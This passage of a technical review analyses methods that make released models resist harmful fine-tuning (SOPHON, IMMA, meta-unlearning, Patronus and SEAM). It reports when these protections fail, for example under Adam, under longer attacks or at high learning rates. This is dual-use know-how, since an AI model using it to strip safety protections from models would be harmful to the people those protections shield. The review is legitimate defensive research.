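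The main test used CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights. Deng and colleagues trained it on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from the large ImageNet collection, and made CIFAR-10 the forbidden task. The default attacker fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs with Momentum, a simpler optimizer than Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The team ran each attack five times.

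SOPHON tests three ways of fine-tuning: training all the weights, replacing the last layer with a randomly initialized one and then training all the weights, and training only a new last layer. The results are from 2024, and all values are accuracies in percent.

| Starting model | Original task before the attack | CIFAR-10, all weights | CIFAR-10, all weights and new last layer | CIFAR-10, new last layer only |
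|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7 | – | – |
| Unprotected | 99.6 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 44.5 |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 10.4 |

Non-transferable learning gave no protection against full fine-tuning and lowered accuracy on the original task by more than nine points. SOPHON limited the attacker to between 10.4% and 15.2% accuracy. The third kind of attack is weak even without protection, because the unprotected model ends up less accurate than the network that started from random weights.

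SOPHON lowers accuracy on the original task by 3.4 percentage points, which raises the number of mistakes on the 500-picture ImageNette test set from two to 19. The team never adapts a protected model to a permitted third task, so the experiments don't show whether the model can still be fine-tuned for permitted tasks.

Deng and colleagues write that they split each forbidden training set in half, one half for the defender and one for the attacker. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the attacker should have had 25,000. But Deng and colleagues count 250 steps per epoch at a batch size of 200, which makes 50,000 pictures. Unless the count is a mistake, the attacker may have trained partly on the same pictures as the defender, and the test would be weaker evidence about pictures the defender had never seen.

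### Training from scratch as the test of success

The most important baseline here is the row for random weights, which shows the accuracy an attacker gets by training from scratch. The defense succeeds if fine-tuning the protected model gives a lower accuracy than that. Deng and colleagues count a result between training from scratch and fine-tuning the unprotected model as a partial success for the attacker. SOPHON succeeds easily, holding the attacker to 15.2%, compared with 62.7% from scratch.

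This standard removes the head start but nothing more, so it protects only tasks in which the head start is large. Deng and colleagues repeated the test with four other forbidden datasets. CINIC and STL contain everyday objects, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. These are the accuracies after 20 epochs:

| Forbidden dataset | Random weights | Unprotected model | SOPHON | SOPHON on the original task |
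|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 96.2 |
| CINIC | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 97.6 |
| STL | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 97.6 |
| SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 97.8 |

The defense removes a head start of about 25 points on STL but only 0.6 points on MNIST, because a network trained from scratch learns to read digits almost perfectly. The protected model is as useless for digits as for objects, but an attacker who wants to read digits can train a new network and do almost as well as with an unprotected pretrained model.

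Although the SVHN accuracy is above 10%, it does not show that the model learned. It was exactly 19.6% in every epoch of every run, and the MNIST accuracy was 11.3% for most of the attack. Both figures match the share of the digit 1 in their test sets, so the model was probably giving the same answer for every picture.

Other kinds of network gave similar results on CIFAR-10. Three sizes of ResNet and a VGG, older designs with 9.6 to 23.5 million weights, ended at 11.9% to 18.0% accuracy. With ResNet-18, pretraining also gave no advantage for protection to remove, since training from scratch reached 72.1% and fine-tuning the unprotected version reached 71.5%. Protection lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.4 to 4.2 points in all five networks, with no clear benefit from size. Deng and colleagues observe that the larger protected networks tended to do better on that task, and they suggest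 that combining both aims may be easier in larger models, but the unprotected networks rank in much the same order.

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) make the comparison in terms of computing time. They define the strength of a defense as the time an attacker needs to reach some level of performance from the protected model, divided by the time needed from the original one. Failed attempts count towards the attacker's time. They also consider an alternative to training from scratch, in which the attacker distills the released model by training a new network to imitate its outputs. With SOPHON, the attacker would train a fresh network to copy the model's behavior on the original pictures, then fine-tune that network. Deng and colleagues didn't try this, and their baseline doesn't cover an attacker who downloads someone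 else's unprotected classifier.

### Learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers

Deng and colleagues then varied the attack's batch size from 50 to 250, which made little difference. The protected model ended at 8.1% to 9.9% each time. At the smallest batch size, the attack lasted 20,000 steps, 400 times as long as the simulated attacks.

The learning rate mattered more. At 0.001, the protected model stayed at 10.0% while the unprotected one reached 87.2%. At 0.01, the protected model averaged 39.2% and the unprotected one 41.9%. Results for both varied by more than 30 points between runs, so whether fine-tuning worked at this rate depended largely on luck, and the protection made no visible difference. Deng and colleagues consider 0.01 too high for fine-tuning, which is reasonable if an attacker wants reliable results but may not be if the attacker can try several times and keep the best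 run. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' criticism that such defenses are vulnerable to large learning rates, even though SOPHON's simulated attacks included this rate.

The most informative test compared optimizers. The last column gives accuracy after 30 more epochs, which the team ran only if accuracy was still rising.

| Attacker's optimizer | Random weights, 20 epochs | Unprotected model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
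|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

With Adam, the protected model's accuracy was still 10.0% after ten epochs. It reached 23.2% after 15 and 50.2% after 20, and after 50 epochs it was well above that of the network trained from scratch. Adagrad's average combines very different results. Its standard deviation was 32.4 points, about what it would be if three of the five runs had reached 76% and the other two had stayed at 10%. An attacker's fine-tuning run seems either to recover much higher accuracy or to stay stuck near 10%.

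Deng and colleagues simulated only Adam and take the results for Momentum and Nesterov as evidence that the resistance carries over to optimizers outside the simulation, which it does for those two. But Adam broke the defense, so the failure can't be explained by an unfamiliar optimizer. The difference was the attack's length. The protection against Adam lasted about 2,500 steps, far longer than the 50 in the simulation, and then failed. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in defenses for language models that rely on a short simulated attack. Nothing maintains the protection once the attacker trains for longer than the defender prepared for.

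The length of fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it either, because Momentum made no progress in 20,000 steps. Plausibly, the simulated fine-tuning leaves the model in a region where the attacker's gradient with respect to the weights is tiny. Momentum takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it would barely move there. Adam, Adadelta and Adagrad rescale their steps by the size of past gradients, so a tiny gradient slows them much less. If this is right, SOPHON produces something like the plateau that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, and a plateau delays an adaptive optimizer without stopping it. Deng and colleagues don't report the size of the attacker's gradient during fine-tuning, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

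### The claim in the abstract

In their abstract, Deng and colleagues write that fine-tuning a protected model "incurs an overhead comparable to or even greater than training from scratch". They also list five optimizers among the conditions in which they confirmed SOPHON's robustness. They report the 50-epoch results in the body of the paper, where they describe the outcome as "slightly better than training from scratch". By their figures, a persistent attacker gains 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points over training from scratch, but needs about ten times as many epochs (40 to 50 instead of three or four).

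The statement about overhead is accurate but incomplete, because the ten-fold effort produces a better classifier. A fresh network's accuracy levels off in the low sixties within a few epochs, and training it for longer on the same pictures gains very little. An attacker who needs 75% accuracy can get it from the protected model in 50 epochs but, on this evidence, not by training a fresh network. On Deng and colleagues' own scale this is a partial success, since the attacker recovers around half of the head start. The symposium's reviewers raised the same point among their concerns.

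The attack also takes little training. Fifty epochs, enough to get past the defense, come to about 12,500 steps on small images. Building the defense with the default settings took 120,000 simulated steps, roughly ten times as many. The attacker needs no special insight, because Adam is usually the first optimizer people try.

Sakamoto and colleagues give a general reason to expect this kind of result. They argue that a defender will struggle to find weights that resist gradient descent if the search itself uses gradient descent. They tried a simplified version of this search on a small digit classifier, looking for weights that made the loss much sharper without changing the network's behavior. None of their runs found any, although such weights exist. SOPHON shows that such a search can sometimes succeed, since it used gradient descent to find weights that resist Momentum for a long time.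 But SOPHON's search has more freedom than the one on the digit classifier, because it may change the model's behavior on forbidden pictures.

### An independent benchmark

Hong and colleagues tested SOPHON on their own benchmark, alongside four methods for non-transferable learning. They used a VGG-13 network and the datasets CIFAR and STL, with one as the original task and the other as the forbidden one. This pair is harder than ImageNette and CIFAR-10 because CIFAR and STL contain the same classes and differ mainly in the style of the pictures, so the model has to recognize an airplane in one dataset but fail to recognize it in the other.

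Even before any attack, the model trained with SOPHON had an accuracy of 69.5% on the original task, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, and 24.8% on the forbidden task, well above chance. Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on a tenth of the forbidden training set for up to 50 epochs. This raised the forbidden accuracy to 72.9%, or to 68.5% when they replaced the last layer first. Training only the last layer did not raise it, as in the original tests.

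The strongest of these attacks brought the other four methods to between 15.9% and 58.4% accuracy on the forbidden task. SOPHON, the only one of the five with simulated fine-tuning, had the highest, at 72.9%. The attacks on the other methods often ruined the original task as well, but the attacked SOPHON model kept most of its accuracy on that task, scoring 68.0%.

Attackers on this benchmark could raise SOPHON's accuracy on the forbidden task without labeled forbidden pictures, and SOPHON doesn't simulate such attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the original data raised that accuracy to as much as 38.1%. An attack designed to undo non-transferable learning, also using only original data, raised it to 60.1%. With unlabeled forbidden pictures, the best of six methods reached 56.7%.

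These results are limited evidence against the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well it performed before the attacks, and those settings may not be the best for resisting them. They trained for at most 50 epochs, although they note that SOPHON needs an extremely high number. They also give no accuracy for a network trained from scratch on the same small set of forbidden pictures, so we can't tell how much of the head start survived. Even so, SOPHON's near-chance results on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to a forbidden task that closely resembles the original one.

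## SOPHON's denial-of-service loss for diffusion models

SOPHON also covers diffusion models. Deng and colleagues trained one on small pictures of everyday things and wanted to stop anyone from fine-tuning it to generate faces. They kept the alternating suppression and repair loops from their work on classifiers. But ICE and KLU require class probabilities, which a diffusion model doesn't output, so suppression needs a different loss.

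### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. It learns to do this from pictures that the developer has deliberately made noisy:

1. The developer picks a training picture $x_0$ and a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$.
2. For every number in the picture (a color picture has three per pixel), the developer draws a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These values make up the noise $\epsilon$.
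3. The developer mixes the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

4. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs a guess $\hat\epsilon$ at the noise. Training lowers the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2$, averaged over many pictures and steps.

The developer fixes the numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. They fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so the picture is almost intact at the first step and almost pure noise at the last.

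To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at step $T$ and works backwards. In the notation of Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, each backward step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right)+\sigma_t z$$

where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that belongs to step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $z$ is a little fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. The bracket subtracts some of the noise that the network thinks it sees. If the network predicts zero, the bracket subtracts nothing, and the step only rescales the noisy picture and adds more noise. Repeating this doesn't produce a picture.

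### A loss with a stopping point

The obvious way to suppress the forbidden task is to maximize the simulated attacker's squared error. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is $2(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon)$, which grows in proportion to the error. Suppose the defender could adjust the prediction directly, with learning rate $\eta$. Each step would then multiply the error by $1+2\eta$:

$$\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\;\leftarrow\;(1+2\eta)\,(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon)$$

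The error would grow geometrically, and like cross-entropy it has no upper limit at which the defender is finished.

The denial-of-service (DoS) loss is the squared size of the prediction itself:

$$L_{\text{DoS}}=\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DoS}}}{\partial\hat\epsilon}=2\hat\epsilon$$

The defender minimizes it. The same calculation now multiplies the prediction by $1-2\eta$ at each step, so it shrinks toward zero and the gradient shrinks with it. The true noise doesn't appear in the formula at all. (The simulated attacker still needs it, because that attacker trains with the ordinary squared error.)

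Zero is also a sensible target because it gives nothing away. If a model predicts the same constant $c$ for every noise value, its expected squared error per value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon-c)^2\big]=1+c^2$$

because the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The best constant is therefore zero, with an error of 1, and this is the error of a model that has no information about the noise. Higher errors are possible, but they can be less safe. A model that predicted $-\epsilon$ would have an error of 4, and an attacker could turn it into a perfect model by flipping the sign, much as swapping the labels repairs an inverted two-class classifier. In this respect the DoS loss resembles KLU, whose target is also the answer of a model that knows nothing.

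As with ICE and KLU, the attacker's gradient with respect to the output is still large at this point (here it is $-2\epsilon$), so resistance to fine-tuning has to come from the simulated attacks.

Deng and colleagues show three failed runs that maximized the squared error. In some, the loss became an invalid number, and in one it suddenly dropped to zero repeatedly. The DoS loss stayed stable for 5,000 iterations. As with the classifiers, they don't report how many squared-error runs succeeded.

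### Faces as the forbidden pictures

The original task used CIFAR-100, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide in a hundred classes. The forbidden pictures came from CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The attacker trained all the weights, because this kind of network has no separate last layer of the sort attackers usually replace. All results are mean squared errors on faces, so higher is better for the defender.

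| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 0.614 | 0.511 | 0.483 |
| Unprotected | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| SOPHON | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.892 | 0.750 |

The protected model's error starts at 0.990, almost exactly the error of predicting zero. If its output were the correct output scaled down, it would be at about 0.5% of the correct magnitude. On CIFAR-100 the protection raised the error only from 0.478 to 0.500.

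After 20 epochs, the attacker had brought the protected model down to 0.705, while a network trained from random weights had reached 0.479 after falling below 0.705 in its first epoch. Compared with training from scratch, the defense worked throughout the test.

But the error was still falling when the test ended. By then the attacker had closed more than half of the gap between 0.990 and 0.479. The error fell by 0.009 per epoch over the last five epochs, and at that rate it would reach 0.479 after about 25 more. It might take longer, because loss curves usually flatten. The runs varied by less than 0.001, so the decline is not noise. Deng and colleagues extended the attacks on classifiers to 50 epochs when accuracy was still rising, but they don't report doing so here.

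The choice of optimizer makes this more worrying. Deng and colleagues use Momentum unless they specify otherwise, and they name no other optimizer for this experiment. Momentum made almost no progress against their protected classifier, while Adam eventually broke it. If the attack on the diffusion model used Momentum, it was slowly succeeding with the optimizer that SOPHON otherwise resisted best, and nobody knows how fast Adam would have been.

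It is also hard to tell from these errors how good the faces would look. Before any fine-tuning on faces, the unprotected model had an error of 0.477 on them, slightly better than the fresh network after 20 epochs of training on faces alone. So the error mostly reflects general skill at removing noise, which a model can have without being able to generate a convincing face. Deng and colleagues made their sample pictures by adding noise to existing photographs and having each model restore them. After the attack, the protected model could hardly restore faces but still restored CIFAR-100 images well. The researchers did not measure how realistic newly generated faces are.

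The SOPHON paper repeats the experiment with FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, and shows the result only as a graph. Fine-tuning did not lower the protected model's error on FFHQ. This looks like a stronger result than the one on CelebA, but it may only reflect a shorter attack. The training sets contained 8,000 pictures from FFHQ and 160,000 from CelebA, so at the same batch size, 20 epochs on FFHQ have as many steps as one epoch on CelebA. After one epoch on CelebA, the protected model had barely improved either.

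The diffusion model in these tests was small and took no text input. SOPHON would matter in practice only if a similar method worked on text-to-image models.

### Raising the error of a text-to-image model

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion learn with the same squared error, but the network also receives a prompt, which a text encoder has turned into numbers. A defender can therefore name the forbidden content in a prompt. An attacker can fine-tune these models with little compute by using methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them.

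Zheng and Yeh (2023) call the defense in *IMMA* immunization. They often apply it to a model that has already had a concept erased, meaning it was trained to draw something else when the prompt names that concept. Fine-tuning can undo this erasure. In tests on ten kinds of object, the erased model drew the right object 1.3% of the time, according to an image classifier, and 45.5% of the time after three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning.

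IMMA's objective has the familiar two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\;L\big(x_D,c;\theta,\phi^{*}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}L\big(x_A,c;\theta,\phi\big)$$

Here $c$ is the forbidden concept, $x_A$ and $x_D$ are separate batches of pictures of it, $\phi$ contains the weights that the simulated attacker trains, and $L$ is the ordinary diffusion loss. The attacker takes only one step per round but continues from where it stopped in the last one, so it gets stronger as the defense does. When Zheng and Yeh restarted the attacker every round, the protected model still learned the forbidden concept.

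With IMMA, the relearned objects appeared in only 2.2% of the pictures. But accuracy on the nine other objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and to 25.5% in the model protected against relearning garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh call this a limitation. At least part of the drop occurs because IMMA's algorithm has no counterpart to SOPHON's repair loop.

The protection was also weaker against DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model one particular object from a few photographs. For two of ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, the immunized model imitated the photographs better than the unprotected one did.

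Unlike SOPHON, IMMA maximizes the error, an approach that Deng and colleagues found unstable. Zheng and Yeh still got usable models, perhaps because they changed only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. The simulated attacker also matters. When they removed it and only maximized the error on a wooden pot, the model made poor pictures even after they adapted it to a purse.

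Maximizing the model's error on a forbidden concept may only hide its knowledge of that concept. *GIFT* (2025) therefore adds a second loss, adapted from RepNoise, that is meant to destroy the information about the concept that remains in the intermediate layers.

### Damaging the concepts nearby

Gao and colleagues argue that models relearn erased concepts partly because erasure leaves related concepts intact. For example, a model that no longer draws nudity can still draw skin, and an attacker can use that ability to restore the nudity. Their method, meta-unlearning, is meant to set the weights so that fine-tuning on the forbidden concept destroys the related ones.

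After a simulated attack, they reward a high error on the forbidden pictures and also reward any rise in the error on harmless pictures. For a simulated attack of one step with learning rate $\tau$, the loss they minimize is approximately

$$-L_{\text{forb}}+\tau\,\lVert g_{\text{forb}}\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\; g_{\text{forb}}\cdot g_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of the error on one kind of picture and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. The first term raises the forbidden error at release. The middle one shrinks the attacker's gradient, which slows relearning. The last one makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that a step toward nudity is a step away from the harmless pictures.

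This is closer to a model that destroys itself than anything in SOPHON. The denial-of-service loss makes the attacker's model fail at generating faces but doesn't reward damage to its other abilities.

Gao and colleagues added their objective, meta-unlearning, to six existing erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the results on a varied set of nude pictures. They used a detector to measure the share of generated pictures that contained nudity. After 50 steps, the average over the six methods was 27.3% with erasure alone and 11.0% with meta-unlearning. After 300 steps, it was 39.6% and 28.9%. The defense slowed the attacker down, but the relative reduction it achieved fell from about 60% to 27% between those two points.

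The destruction didn't last either. After a single step of harmful fine-tuning, one protected model could no longer draw anything resembling a human for the prompt "woman", but by the twelfth step it was drawing women again, though badly. Continued training seems to restore this ability, probably because pictures of nudity are also pictures of people. The team's sample pictures show that the protected models still made normal pictures after 100 training steps on harmless data. SOPHON's diffusion model was never tested this way.

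### Decoding to a blank picture

The closest successor to the DoS loss is *Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), whose team overlaps with SOPHON's. They write that earlier methods for preventing fine-tuning can't readily be applied to text-to-image models, which have several components and far more pre-training knowledge. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they protect the denoising network and the decoder that turns the network's compressed output into a full-size picture.

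The method first trains the decoder to return a blank picture for pornographic input and the normal picture for everything else. This works like a safety filter on the output, but an attacker can't delete it from the code because it is part of the decoder's weights. During training, an image-recognition network's features are used to measure how close a picture is to a black one. The paper reports that this did less damage to ordinary pictures than comparing pixel by pixel.

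Li and colleagues then make both components resist fine-tuning by simulating attacks of 20 steps. They initially write the problem as maximizing the attacker's squared error, but note that this is hard to make converge and instead minimize the distance to a harmless output. SOPHON's DoS loss follows the same reasoning, but it pushes the predicted noise to zero, which leaves a picture full of noise, whereas pushing the decoder's output to zero gives a black picture. Patronus also recalculates the balance between protection and ordinary performance in every round, while SOPHON alternates between the two.

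To test the result, the team fine-tuned the noise-removing network on 200 pornographic pictures with captions. They used the CLIP score to measure how well the generated pictures matched unsafe prompts. Black pictures scored about 15. Patronus stayed near 17.5 throughout the attack, while a model with an ordinary erasure defense jumped to 32.5 after one step. On harmless prompts, the protected model's pictures were about as realistic as the original's.

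Li and colleagues also tested when the protection fails. It held against attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 steps, but beyond that the model began to produce unsafe pictures occasionally. A run of 500 steps is 25 times as long as the simulated attacks, but still short for fine-tuning.

The developers of these defenses reported these limits themselves, and an independent test of IMMA and three other immunization methods was less favorable. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that protection weakens substantially, and sometimes disappears, when the real fine-tuning differs from the fine-tuning simulated during immunization. They did not test SOPHON, meta-unlearning or Patronus, but all three also train against simulated attackers.

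## SEAM, which sets harmful and general gradients against each other

SEAM protects a language model through gradient coupling, in which the defender shapes the released weights so that a training step toward harmful answers also reduces the model's general ability. Wang and colleagues at Stony Brook University released the method in May 2025 and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Meta-unlearning for diffusion models has a similar term, which Gao and colleagues derived from the effect of a simulated attack. SEAM applies the idea directly to a language model's gradients, without simulating a run of harmful fine-tuning.

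### The effect of one harmful step

Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful questions with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{gen}}$ the gradient of its loss on harmless questions with ordinary answers. An attacker who takes one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\,g_{\text{harm}}$ from the weights. If the step is small, the general loss becomes

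$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{harm}})\approx L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)-\eta\;g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{gen}}$$

The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The harmful step also improves general ability when the dot product is positive, and raises the general loss when it is negative.

Suppose that a model has only two weights, that its harmful gradient is (3, 4) and that the learning rate is 0.01. The step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25. Its effect on the general loss depends on the general gradient:

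| General gradient | Dot product | Cosine of the angle | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −24 | −0.96 | +0.24 |

With the general gradient in the bottom row, the attacker loses almost as much on general data as they gain on harmful data. SEAM's coupling loss, which Wang and colleagues call the self-destructive loss, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

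$$L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)=\frac{g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{gen}}}{\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert}$$

The cosine can't fall below −1, so minimizing it gives the defender a finite target, as with SOPHON's losses. A defender who minimized the dot product instead could keep lowering it by making the gradients longer. But the cosine ignores length, and the damage from a step is proportional to the length of the general gradient, so two models with the same cosine could lose their abilities at very different speeds.

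If the gradients oppose each other, a training step on harmless data also raises the loss on harmful data. Harmless fine-tuning should therefore strengthen the model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning, at least at first.

The attacks in the main tests use AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each entry of the step, which multiplies each term in the gradients' dot product by its own positive factor. If the gradients are exactly opposed, none of the terms is positive, and rescaling can't change that. Otherwise the terms can have mixed signs, and rescaling can change the sign of their sum. A negative cosine alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an AdamW step does damage.

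The formula also describes only one small step from the released weights. An attack takes hundreds of steps and the gradients change along the way, so the theory doesn't show whether they stay opposed for long enough. In their survey of fifteen defenses, Zloczower and colleagues classify SEAM as a "coupling trap" and point out that nothing enforces the coupling once the weights are public, though they didn't test SEAM itself.

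### The three losses

SEAM adds two further losses to the coupling loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\log L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+\beta\,L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

The unlearning loss is $-\log L_{\text{harm}}$, where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the cross-entropy on harmful answers. Wang and colleagues describe this logarithm only in words, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) write it out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. By default, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.01.

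The unlearning loss is meant to lengthen the attack. Coupling damages the model with each fine-tuning step, so an attacker who needs only a few steps might finish before the model has lost much of its general ability. If the harmful loss is high at release, the attacker needs more steps and does more damage.

Maximizing a cross-entropy can run out of control, as SOPHON's developers found. The logarithm slows this down, because the gradient of the unlearning loss is

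$$\nabla\big(-\log L_{\text{harm}}\big)=-\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}}{L_{\text{harm}}}$$

For the same underlying gradient, the push on the weights is a tenth as strong when the harmful loss is 10 as when it is 1. Raising the harmful loss from 1 to 2 lowers the unlearning loss by 0.69, while raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it by less than 0.1. The unlearning loss can still fall without limit, but each further increase in the harmful loss lowers it by less. The team applies this ascent layer by layer, a technique from RepNoise, because it found that this lengthens the attack more effectively.

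$L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the cross-entropy on refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one refusal for each harmful prompt in the training set, and the protected model learns to reproduce them. Wang and colleagues rely on this loss to preserve the model's usefulness, even though it involves no ordinary tasks. They use it partly because some models refuse too rarely to begin with, which training on refusals corrects, and partly because it preserved general ability better than training on harmless data did in their experiments. They think refusal training does this by counterbalancing the unlearning loss and keeping the model's internal representations of harmful prompts stable.

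The harmless data therefore affect the objective only through the direction of their gradient. Unlike TAR, SEAM has no term that rewards good performance on harmless text, so its objective doesn't require the model to stay good at ordinary tasks. Only testing can show whether it does.

### Estimating the gradient of the coupling loss

The coupling loss is computed from gradients, so minimizing it requires second derivatives. SOPHON's shortcut of ignoring second derivatives wouldn't work here, because every term in the coupling loss's gradient contains them. Wang and colleagues instead estimate these terms from differences between gradients.

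Let $H_{\text{harm}}$ and $H_{\text{gen}}$ be the Hessians of the two losses, $u_{\text{harm}}$ and $u_{\text{gen}}$ the gradients scaled to length 1, and $c$ the cosine between them. The derivatives of the numerator and of one of the lengths in the denominator are

$$\nabla\big(g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{gen}}\big)=H_{\text{harm}}\,g_{\text{gen}}+H_{\text{gen}}\,g_{\text{harm}},\qquad \nabla\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert=H_{\text{harm}}\,u_{\text{harm}}$$

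The other length has the same form. Putting these into the quotient rule and collecting the terms for each Hessian gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{couple}}=\frac{H_{\text{harm}}\,\delta_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert}+\frac{H_{\text{gen}}\,\delta_{\text{gen}}}{\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert}$$

with

$$\delta_{\text{harm}}=u_{\text{gen}}-c\,u_{\text{harm}},\qquad \delta_{\text{gen}}=u_{\text{harm}}-c\,u_{\text{gen}}$$

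The vector $\delta_{\text{harm}}$ is the part of the general direction perpendicular to the harmful gradient. Only this part matters, since changing a gradient's length doesn't change the angle between the two gradients. Both $\delta$ vectors have length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which goes to zero as the gradients approach exact opposition, so the coupling loss stops changing the model once it reaches its minimum.

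A full Hessian for a model with seven billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The formula needs each Hessian only multiplied by one vector, and that product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along the vector. The defender can measure it by moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ and computing the gradient again:

$$H_{\text{harm}}\,\delta_{\text{harm}}\approx\frac{g_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\epsilon\,\delta_{\text{harm}})-g_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

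Doing the same for the general loss and substituting both results gives the estimate

$$\widehat{\nabla L}_{\text{couple}}=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\epsilon\delta_{\text{harm}})-g_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert}+\frac{g_{\text{gen}}(\theta+\epsilon\delta_{\text{gen}})-g_{\text{gen}}(\theta)}{\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert}\right)$$

Each training step thus needs four ordinary gradients for the coupling loss, two at the current weights and two at slightly displaced ones.

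A theorem in the paper bounds the error of this estimate. For small $\epsilon$, the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$. It is larger where the curvature of the losses changes quickly with the weights and where the gradients are small. The proof assumes that the curvature changes at a limited rate only near the current weights, not everywhere.

By the theorem alone, the smallest possible $\epsilon$ would be best, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The displacement has a length of at most $\epsilon$, spread over billions of weights. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, a typical weight in a seven-billion-weight model would move by about 10⁻¹¹. If the weight is around 0.02, that is too small a change to store in a 32-bit floating-point number. The two gradients are then almost identical, and dividing their difference by $\epsilon$ magnifies the rounding error.

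To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models with the coupling loss alone, using values of $\epsilon$ from 0.000001 to 0.1. The smallest value and all values from 0.01 upward either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse after one. They used 0.001 in their other experiments.

### Tests on Llama-2-7B

The main tests use the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The harmful data come from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in 14 categories of harm, and the harmless data come from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. The defender has 4,000 examples of each, along with the 4,000 refusals. Training uses a learning rate of 0.00002 and runs for 500 steps with a batch size of eight, which is enough to see each example once.

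The standard attack fine-tunes all the weights on 1,000 other harmful examples from BeaverTails. It lasts 250 steps with a batch size of four. Before the attack, the protected and unprotected models both had a harmfulness score of 5.0%, and their zero-shot scores were 50.8% and 51.6%. The harmfulness score here is the average score that a classifier gives for the "harmful" label. These are the averages from 20 runs at each learning rate, in percent:

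| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Zero-shot, unprotected | Zero-shot, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

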